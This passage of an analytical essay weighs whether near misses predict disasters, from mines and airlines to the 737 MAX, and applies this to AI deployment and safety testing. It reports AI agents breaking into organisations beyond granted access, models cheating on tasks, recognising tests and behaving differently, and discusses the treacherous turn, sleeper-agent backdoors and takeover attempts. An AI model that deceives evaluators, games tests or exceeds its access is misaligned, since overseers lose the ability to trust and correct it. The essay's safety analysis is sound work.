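Large mines have more incidents of every kind, so much of the apparent link is due to size. After adjusting for size, a modest but real link remains for disabling injuries and near misses. The paper equates about 83 near misses with one disabling injury, but this adds effects that the model multiplies. The correct figure is about 25, since 1.08²⁵ is roughly 6.8.

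Total working days lost was a better predictor. Mines that lost more than 100 days in a year were 2.69 times as likely to have a fatal accident the next year as mines with similar working hours that lost none. But there were only 668 fatal accidents in 13 years, so at most 2.4% of the mines had one, and nearly all the mines flagged this way in a given year will have no death the next year.

The causes of near misses and deaths differ more than the triangle implies. Roof falls made up 73% of the reported near misses but only 9% of the deaths. Powered haulage (trucks, conveyors and similar equipment) accounted for 29% of the deaths but less than 0.5% of the near misses. This is partly because the reporting rule covers an unplanned roof fall but not a truck that narrowly misses a miner. A mine manager who studied every reported near miss would therefore have learned almost nothing about haulage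 accidents.

Construction data seem to support the triangle even less. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examined 15 years of monthly records from ten companies. TRIR is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours of work. Between 96% and 98% of the variation in TRIR was random, and TRIR had no detectable link with deaths. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a TRIR of 1.0, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66.

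The paper reports a total of 3.26 trillion hours. This must be a mistake, because ten companies would have needed about 100 million full-time workers to reach it. The paper also omits the number of deaths, and if there were few, a real link could have gone undetected. Still, its result agrees with the mine study better than it first seems to, because ordinary injuries lost their predictive power there too once the model included hours worked.

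### Do airlines with more incidents crash more?

If minor incidents revealed poor safety, the airlines with the most incidents should have the most deaths. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang checked this in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). Their measure of risk is the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight will die:

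*Q* = *V* / *N*

*N* is the number of flights, and *V* is the sum of the shares of passengers killed on each, so a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2. The main US carriers flew 44.7 million domestic flights from 1987 to 1996 with a *V* of 6.63, a risk of about one in 6.5 million.

Barnett and Wang then compared each major airline's risk with its rate of non-fatal events from January 1990 to March 1996. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose together perfectly, and a negative correlation means airlines with more events tended to have fewer deaths.

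| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Every correlation has the opposite sign to the one the theory predicts, and the mismatch grows as the events become more serious. The safer reading is that incident counts did not help passengers tell which airlines to avoid, rather than that incidents make an airline safer. With perhaps ten airlines to compare, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.6 in either direction to stand out from chance, and careful airlines may also report more incidents.

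Fatal accidents were not a much better guide. USAir's risk was about five times that of its main rivals in 1987–1996, but about a fifth of theirs in the previous decade. Barnett and Wang calculated that, even if all the airlines were equally safe, there was an 11% chance that one would have as large a share of the losses as USAir had.

They still think that safety staff should study each incident for what it can teach. Airlines don't always learn from theirs. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found, in American data from 1990 to 2007, that airlines improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without clear signs of serious danger. This matches the laboratory experiments in which people who had escaped harm felt safer.

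The National Academy of Engineering calls near misses inherently ambiguous because they are evidence of both safety and danger. For example, nine valves stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants without a meltdown, which could be used to argue that the plants were safe or that they were dangerous. At 95% confidence, this record is compatible with a chance of meltdown as high as 28% each time a valve stuck open.

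The committee also found that the law discourages good records, because a company that documents a precursor and does nothing may face greater liability after an accident. Some companies therefore prefer to report precursors by word of mouth. The committee firmly believed that precursor programs are often worth their cost, but knew of no comprehensive study that had weighed the costs against the benefits. Its case for the programs seems sound where a report uncovers an unknown way for a system to fail. The evidence is much weaker for using the number of reports to predict who will have the next disaster.

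### The 737 MAX: a crash as the warning

Some dangers are recognized only after people die. In October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. A different crew had survived the same malfunction on the aircraft's previous flight the day before.

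According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that the system's good performance on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, but the MAX version had important differences that pilots did not know about. The mistake resembles the one with Ariane 5's software.

The FAA issued a directive to pilots on 7 November, and FlightGlobal reports that it finished a risk analysis on 3 December. The analysis projected as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the flaw. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and grounded it only after a second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, killed 157 people on 10 March 2019. That was 133 days after the first crash, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report*.

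According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds. The projected 15 crashes therefore imply about 1,500 malfunctions over the fleet's life (15 ÷ 0.01). If the FAA had assumed that one crew in ten would fail, it would have projected 150 crashes. The result depended almost entirely on a guess about how crews would react amid confusing alarms, and the only evidence from real flights was one crew that had recovered and one that had not. Neither crew had seen the directive, so the FAA had some reason to expect better, but little reason to expect 99 in 100 to succeed.

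The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* restates the projection as one crash every two or three years. At that average rate, the chance of another crash within 133 days was between 11% and 17%. It would have been even lower for the actual fleet, which was far smaller than the 4,800 aircraft in the analysis. It seems much more likely that the estimate was too low than that the second crash was bad luck.

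*FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (Roll Call, 2019) reports the FAA's statement that it had used the analysis to validate its directive. But the Lion Air crash passes all five tests, including the last, since the agency accepted the cost of grounding the aircraft after a second crash. Corcoran gives a smaller example of the same failure. In January 2002 a hospital in Connecticut killed a patient by giving her nitrous oxide instead of oxygen, and three days later it killed another patient in the same operating room in the same way.

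### Known hazards and unknowable ones

Kroll and colleagues call it a misconception that rare disasters are freak accidents. They argue that the "risks and hazards were well-known beforehand" and that social, political and economic pressures kept people from acting. Downer's idea of an epistemic accident contradicts their argument for at least some disasters.

The eight cases favour Kroll and colleagues more than Downer. Somebody had identified the hazard before Three Mile Island, the two shuttle losses and the failure of Aloha's joints. Ariane's engineers had listed the conversion that failed among seven that might overflow, and the franc's floor was openly temporary. None of the eight was purely unknowable. This doesn't refute Downer, who thinks epistemic accidents are a minority, because a sample of eight could easily include none.

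"Well-known" is also a broad term. Kroll and colleagues describe the Challenger risk more narrowly, as one known to some people across many separate teams. They also accept Perrow's point that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system. Both claims can be true only if people can know about a hazard without foreseeing how it will end in disaster. This happened in the Aloha case, where mechanics and Boeing's engineers knew about the cracks but almost nobody expected a roof to come off.

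The verdict on the 737 MAX in the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) is compatible with both views. It blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management, and very weak oversight by the FAA. The engineers' faulty assumptions are closer to Downer's kind of error. But Downer's idea requires good reasons for the false belief, and the FAA had few good reasons for its confidence in pilots.

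The larger weakness in Kroll and colleagues' argument is that all their examples are failures. Any big organisation has a long list of known hazards, most of which will never kill anyone, and its managers can't tell from the list which one will. They can still decide to fix known hazards without waiting for proof, as the French regulators did with flood protection. In the example of the ignored complaints, 3,006 organisations would have to act to prevent nine disasters, or 334 for each disaster. If the fix always worked, it would be worth making wherever it cost less than 1/334 as much as a disaster. That standard is easy to meet for a page of new instructions to reactor operators and much harder to meet for grounding a fleet of airliners.

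## What deployment can and cannot reveal about AI

AI developers can often act on a warning faster than an airline can, because they can retrain or withdraw a model within days. Many release systems they don't fully understand and rely on feedback from deployment to find faults while the harm is still small. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment.

### The case for learning by release

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it once expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones, giving developers no useful practice beforehand. The company therefore treated its early systems with great caution and at first withheld its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, and thinks developers can learn how to make the next one safe by watching how people use the current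 one. It adds that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that it may limit riskier models to secure tests or trusted users.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the history of technology in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Organisations try a new system on unimportant tasks before they trust it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Progress is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed.

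A tool built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why laboratory tests can't replace use. The tool, made by the hospital software company Epic, looked accurate in Epic's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so its accuracy in the checks came partly from cases that doctors had already recognized.

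The case for learning by release needs three things to be true:

- Faults appear first on a scale that people can survive.
- The next system's faults resemble the current system's.
- Someone acts on the lesson before the next system arrives.

The historical cases support these premises unevenly.

| Case | Did the fault first appear on a survivable scale? | Did the lesson carry over? | Did someone act in time? |
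|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes, at Davis-Besse | Yes, almost exactly | No |
| Challenger | Yes, as eroded O-rings | Yes | No |
| Columbia | Yes, as lost foam | Yes | No |
| Fukushima | Not at the plant, but a French plant had flooded | Partly | In France, not in Japan |
| Aloha 243 | Yes, as cracked joints | Yes | Only in part |
| Ariane 5 | No | – | – |
| Mortgage securities | Only as crises in other countries | Yes | No |
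| Swiss franc | No | – | – |
| OpenAI's hacking tests | Yes, inside its own network | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every case in the table except the last is included because something went badly wrong, so at least one premise had to fail in each of those cases. The table can therefore show where learning broke down, but not how often that happens.

### Which faults start small

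Faults tend to start small if they can be partial and ordinary use triggers them. The space shuttle's O-rings eroded slightly on flights before the Challenger disaster, but the number conversion in Ariane 5's software gave no sign of trouble before it failed.

Many AI faults, such as inventing facts or cheating on programming tasks, will appear in thousands of harmless cases before they appear in a harmful one. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an early Microsoft chatbot that behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Users found the problem quickly and the damage was small.

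The premise is weaker for a model that does harm only when it meets a rare opportunity. Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that people decide what a system can reach, since nobody would give it access to anything important until it had proved itself. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face took access that nobody had granted, and they did so during a developer's internal tests, which the caution of hospitals and regulators does not slow.

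### From one model to the next

AI models change much faster than airliners do. Developers release new ones every few months, often with new abilities and new training methods.

Earlier faults seem to be a better guide to the kind of fault that will come next than to its size. A developer who had studied earlier cases of models cheating on tests would have known what sort of behaviour to expect in July 2026, but not that hundreds of agents would cooperate on it.

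Billions of conversations with one model provide excellent evidence about that model but much weaker evidence about its successor. If each release has some chance of introducing a new catastrophic fault, the relevant sample size is the number of releases. Ten releases without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as 26% per release (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Few people would put the chance that high, but they need reasons beyond the clean record to put it lower.

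### Acting in the interval

Babcock & Wilcox had 18 months between the stuck valve at Davis-Besse and the accident at Three Mile Island, and OpenAI had six days between its findings of 5 July and the attack on Hugging Face. Slow progress helps only if someone uses the extra time to act on warnings.

Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will often provide the incentive for safety, with regulation filling the gaps. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has done best. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They believe safety partly explains these outcomes. The pattern rests on four companies, and the outcome for one of them, Tesla, is still undecided. But it is plausible that the market rewards safety in this industry, because everyone can see who caused a car crash.

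They accept that social media went differently, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Some AI incidents are also harder to trace than car accidents, and a company can't lose customers over harm that nobody has traced to it. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice until Anthropic told them.

### Good behaviour as a disguise

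In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument against trusting an AI system's record. He imagined developers who keep an AI in a confined environment and release it only if it behaves well. An AI with harmful goals would have the same reason to behave well there as one with good goals, since either could pursue its goals better once released. The harmful AI might grow more cooperative as it became smarter, until it was strong enough to act on its harmful goals, a change Bostrom called the treacherous turn. If he is right, a safe system and a dangerous one are equally likely to have a clean record, so the record is not evidence for either.

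John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (giving AI systems the goals that people intend), describes less exotic ways for learning to fail in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Wentworth argues that people will probably survive advanced AI if developers can see problems and correct them, so researchers should concentrate on situations where developers can't.

In one such situation, a company pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's screen, and they soon write software that fails silently. Wentworth thinks the same flaw affects reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the highly rated ones. This training removes the faults raters notice but leaves those they miss.

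Other problems go unnoticed because nobody knows what to look for or the harm takes too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test would have had to run for decades to reveal how it harmed people.

The historical cases support Wentworth's point about hidden problems. Thiokol asked NASA to mark the O-ring problem as closed although nobody had solved it. The franc's exchange rate stopped measuring the pressure on the currency once the central bank held the rate steady. Similarly, a model's visible misbehaviour may stop measuring its underlying tendencies once developers train against that misbehaviour.

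But Wentworth separates situations where learning works from those where it fails too sharply. Training on feedback corrects some faults and hides others, and the proportions matter. Leaded petrol did terrible damage, but people eventually understood it and banned it, so feedback did come, though very slowly. Wentworth replies to this kind of point that people have survived hidden problems so far mainly because it was hard to kill everyone with twentieth-century technology.

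### Before and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the objection most strongly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, quoted in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, divides AI development into two periods. In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. In the second, it could do so if it preferred to. Developers can experiment only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second. Engineers would call this a change of operating conditions, like reusing Ariane 4's software on Ariane 5, except that there might be no chance to try again after a failure.

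Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene. MIRI argues in *The Problem* (2025) that many of the problems of superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at everything) do not arise in systems weak enough to be safe. It also expects that the first models that deceive their evaluators will do it badly, which may persuade observers that deception is harmless.

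Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks this conflates two claims. Developers may have to succeed on the first try that really matters, but that does not mean they can learn nothing beforehand. A comment on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes his view that they will learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. This seems right, since Dunn used an event at 9% power to work out what a stuck valve would do at full power. But Dunn had a good theory of how reactors behave, and alignment researchers have nothing comparable for AI models.

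A more detailed reply, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), argues that alignment does not require one enormous jump. People would align an AI about as capable as themselves, this AI would align a slightly more capable one, and so on. The first system would not need perfect goals, and might only need to follow instructions reliably on research projects that take a person a year, including building a more trustworthy successor.

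The dispute is over whether error rates shrink or grow from one generation to the next. Suppose the first system disobeys in 1% of important situations. After ten generations, the rate would be about 0.1% if each generation had 0.8 times the error rate of the one before, and about 14% if each had 1.3 times. One commenter on the post pointed out that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, and that cheating is harder to catch in alignment research, where no automatic check can show whether a change made the next model more obedient.

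The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In Anthropic's new hacking exercise, two newer models caused severe harm much less often than Mythos 5, but forbidden probing increased during one of OpenAI's training runs.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They say developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to catch it lying, and protect whatever it might attack. They class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the question. The comparison is flawed because a deceptive model, unlike an asteroid, may behave differently when it is observed.

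### Warning shots as a policy

If progress is gradual, partial failures should be common. Models are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might attempt something dangerous and fail. Because models are replaced often, one with its own goals also has a reason to act early. The non-review gives the example of an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over that might try anyway because it expected more powerful rivals. Most such attempts would fail and serve as warnings, but if five models each tried independently with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

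In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt the hope that a warning shot will frighten governments into acting. They argue that an AI partway to superintelligence would not do a proportionate share of the damage, so the early signs will probably look minor. A clear disaster would probably come from a fairly weak system, and companies could respond by proposing a smarter one. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that governments did not ban the riskiest virus research after COVID-19.

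They contrast AI with Apollo 1, the spacecraft whose crew died in a fire during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component and traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, and NASA went on to land astronauts on the Moon. They argue that AI developers can't trace bad behaviour to its cause and instead retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

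This is largely true of a model's internal workings, but less so of its behaviour. Anthropic corrected its first diagnosis of the 2026 incidents by rerunning its models. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response to earlier signs as "a collective shrug", but the companies did more than that in 2026. OpenAI closed the test involved and paused part of its training, and Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts.

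But these measures mainly concerned containment, monitoring and testing, and people who saw a threat to humanity in the attack wanted much more. The essayist Gwern Branwen anticipated this disagreement in 2023, calling a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because one person's warning shot is another's easily fixed bug (quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*). In the near-miss experiments, people's caution also depended on how they interpreted an event.

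For an incident to change policy, it has to come early enough, and people have to trace it to AI. They also have to conclude that AI needs restraint, and they may not. A pandemic engineered with AI might never be traced to it, and the pandemic would create demand for AI that designs vaccines. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, the obvious response is to buy AI for defence. Legislators also need a workable proposal ready, as nuclear regulators had for their precursor program when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

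Narayanan and Kapoor would spend less effort on predicting rare disasters. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they favour resilience, meaning institutions that can adapt quickly to harms nobody foresaw. Resilience is useful on almost any view of whether disasters give warning, provided that institutions survive the first serious harm.

### When a model can recognise a test

An O-ring behaves the same way in a laboratory as in a rocket under the same conditions, but software might not. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and turned on full emissions controls only while the test was running. Researchers had exposed the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

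Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas an AI model can acquire a similar ability from its training. Since 2025, system cards from leading developers have described models remarking in their written reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. In some experiments, models misbehaved somewhat more when researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition. A model may have learned that certain puzzles call for a certain kind of answer, so these findings don't show that models are plotting.

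Even so, test recognition weakens the statistics. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, which it does for a share *r* of tests, and misbehaves at a rate *q* the rest of the time. After *n* clean tests, the 95% upper bound on *q* is about:

3 / (*n* × (1 − *r*))

With 1,000 clean tests, the bound on *q* is 0.3% if the model never recognises a test, 3% if it recognises 90% of them, and 30% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no information about *q*.

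Models also make the opposite mistake, as Claude did when it attacked real companies that it had described as simulated. Real use avoids some of this difficulty because developers can watch how the model behaves with actual customers. They can also replay real situations as tests, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. But a model waiting for a rare opportunity would look just as good in ordinary use as in a test.

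### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Even if a model behaves the same way in tests and in use, tests cover far fewer queries. Developers typically evaluate a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model receives billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate which behaviors will appear at the larger scale.

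The researchers first asked each test question many times. A model may refuse to explain how to make a poison 999 times out of 1,000 and answer once, so a single refusal can be misleading. The share of attempts that produce the harmful answer is the query's elicitation probability, *p*. It replaces a yes-or-no result with a measure of how close each query came to causing a failure, much as nuclear regulators score precursors.

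Most of the risk comes from the few worst queries, and Jones and colleagues found that the worst *p* grows with the number of queries in a regular way. They convert each *p* into a score:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of queries in which they would expect to see a score that high, and extend a straight line through the points. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives some reason to expect a line, because the largest values from many different distributions follow one of only three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution.

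If the points lie on a line, −ln *p* falls by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst query in a typical hundred has a *p* of 0.01% and the worst in the whole thousand has a *p* of 0.1%. Between those two points, −ln *p* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or to three-quarters of its value. Repeating that step gives the forecast:

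| Number of queries | −ln *p* for the worst one | Chance that it produces the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5.4% |

A developer who saw only refusals in the original test would learn that, by the time 100,000 queries have arrived, someone is likely to have sent one that gets an answer instead of a refusal about one time in 50.

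Many small risks also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude without the usual refusals to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with the results for up to 90,000 others. They also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale to multiples.

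| What they forecast | Average miss, using the worst queries | Average miss, using all queries |
|---|---|---|
| The worst query's *p* | About 50 times | About 250 times |
| How often a query exceeds a set *p* (from 1,000 queries) | About 6 times | About 11,000 times |
| The chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | About 20 times | About 300 times |

Forecasts of the worst query's *p* were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were that close. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the method produced them in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

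If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten and the average miss was still a factor of 50, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Such forecasts are good enough to decide which problem to investigate first, but not to certify that a model is safe.

The method did better on a test in which a model answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points when no instruction in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choices on such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

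Every forecast assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, with the same mix of users, topics and tricks. The line describes how extreme the worst case becomes as one draws more queries from a single source, and contains no information about other sources. Jones and colleagues hope that past use will represent future use, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for more capable models. Ariane 5's engineers had the same difficulty with Ariane 4's record.

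The forecasts also covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, because checking anything bigger would have required millions or billions of queries. Extending the line in the example above to a billion queries gives the worst query a 29% chance of producing the harmful answer, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

Forecasting has two further limits that matter for agents. Developers have to specify a harmful behaviour before they can count it, so forecasting does not help with dangers nobody has thought of. It would also cost much more for agents, because each of Anthropic's worst runs took many hours, while sampling a chatbot's answer 100 times is cheap. It would probably still cost less than the incidents did.

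### Are AI laboratories normalizing deviance?

Good forecasts would not have helped Thiokol's engineers, because their managers already had the data. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are prone to the same drift that Vaughan described at NASA. They identify four causes in the Challenger, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX accidents, and see all four in AI development.

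| Cause | How it appears in AI companies, on their account |
|---|---|
| Production pressure | Companies and countries race, so those who urge caution must prove their case |
| False assurance from past success | Each release without a catastrophe lowers the standard for the next |
| Structural secrecy | Safety teams' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

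The last of these is the easiest to verify, because the companies publish those policies. Deployment has also given false assurance in at least one case, when METR drew some comfort from the uneventful public use of Opus 4.6 before anyone had found the January break-in.

Barkett and colleagues' account of past disasters is less solid. They attribute Three Mile Island to a culture of informal workarounds, but the operators' most damaging mistake was following their training. They also argue that each of the older disasters had only one of the causes while AI combines them, although their own account of Challenger includes two, production pressure and false assurance.

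Researchers have resigned from AI companies, companies have revised their safety policies, and models have done things that tests did not predict. These events are consistent with an industry drifting towards disaster, but they don't prove it, because they also fit an industry that is learning under difficult conditions. A review of 33 studies found normalized deviance in every high-risk industry it covered, from railways to health care. This makes it more likely that AI companies have it too, but it also makes normalized deviance less useful for predicting which organisations will have a disaster.

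Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that AI companies are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were, and that an O-ring's erosion is much easier to measure than a fault in a model. They suggest a way to tell whether companies are learning or normalizing deviance. If they are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new safety information. If they are normalizing deviance, the changes should follow competitors' releases and make the wording more permissive.

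By that test, OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is ambiguous. Reopening the hacking tests after two days looks like drift. The stricter rules for stopping a run look like learning, though NASA also tightened its rules after Challenger and still lost Columbia.

### Warnings that do not depend on deployment

Developers can provoke failures instead of waiting for them. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with an open internet connection, harmful behaviour was far more common than in Anthropic's own runs. Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can turn up failures too contrived ever to occur in use, and can miss real ones by testing the wrong situations.

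Researchers can plant faults in a model to measure how many a search misses. MIRI cites the January 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions and found that it could conceal them during evaluations. Suppose auditors receive a model with 20 planted faults and find 15 of them, along with 30 faults that nobody planted. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the auditors found about three quarters of them, so the model had about 40 and about ten remain. Natural faults are probably harder to find, so more than ten are likely to remain.

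AI developers can also learn from incidents they already have on record. The precursor program ranks reactor events by how close they came to core damage, and AI developers could rank their incidents by how many safeguards had failed and how many were left. An agent that tries to open a forbidden file and gets an error message would rank far below one that takes control of a server. The ranking also needs to count how many other models behave the same way, since the score for Davis-Besse understated the danger by leaving out operators at similar plants.

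Such a ranking is only as reliable as the reports it is based on. Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault system like the one American aviation uses. Nuclear plants also have a legal duty to report incidents. AI companies may need one too, because a firm that voluntarily reports an embarrassing incident puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that don't report theirs.

Barkett and colleagues would also require new safety evidence for each generation of models, and would treat earlier successful releases as precedent, not proof of safety. They recommend a pre-mortem, in which a team assumes, before a release, that the release has failed and works out the likely chain of decisions that led to the failure. Companies could then release a model in stages, moving to the next stage only with evidence that it is safe, instead of continuing until someone shows that it is dangerous.

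This would slow releases, and the evidence could never support a claim as strong as one failure in a billion hours. It could support narrower claims, such as that agents in a given test have no route to the internet, which someone can check in an afternoon. Marshall's launch constraint on the booster joints was a rule of this kind, and a manager kept waiving it. Barkett and colleagues therefore want the power to halt a release to belong to people outside the management chain under pressure to ship it.
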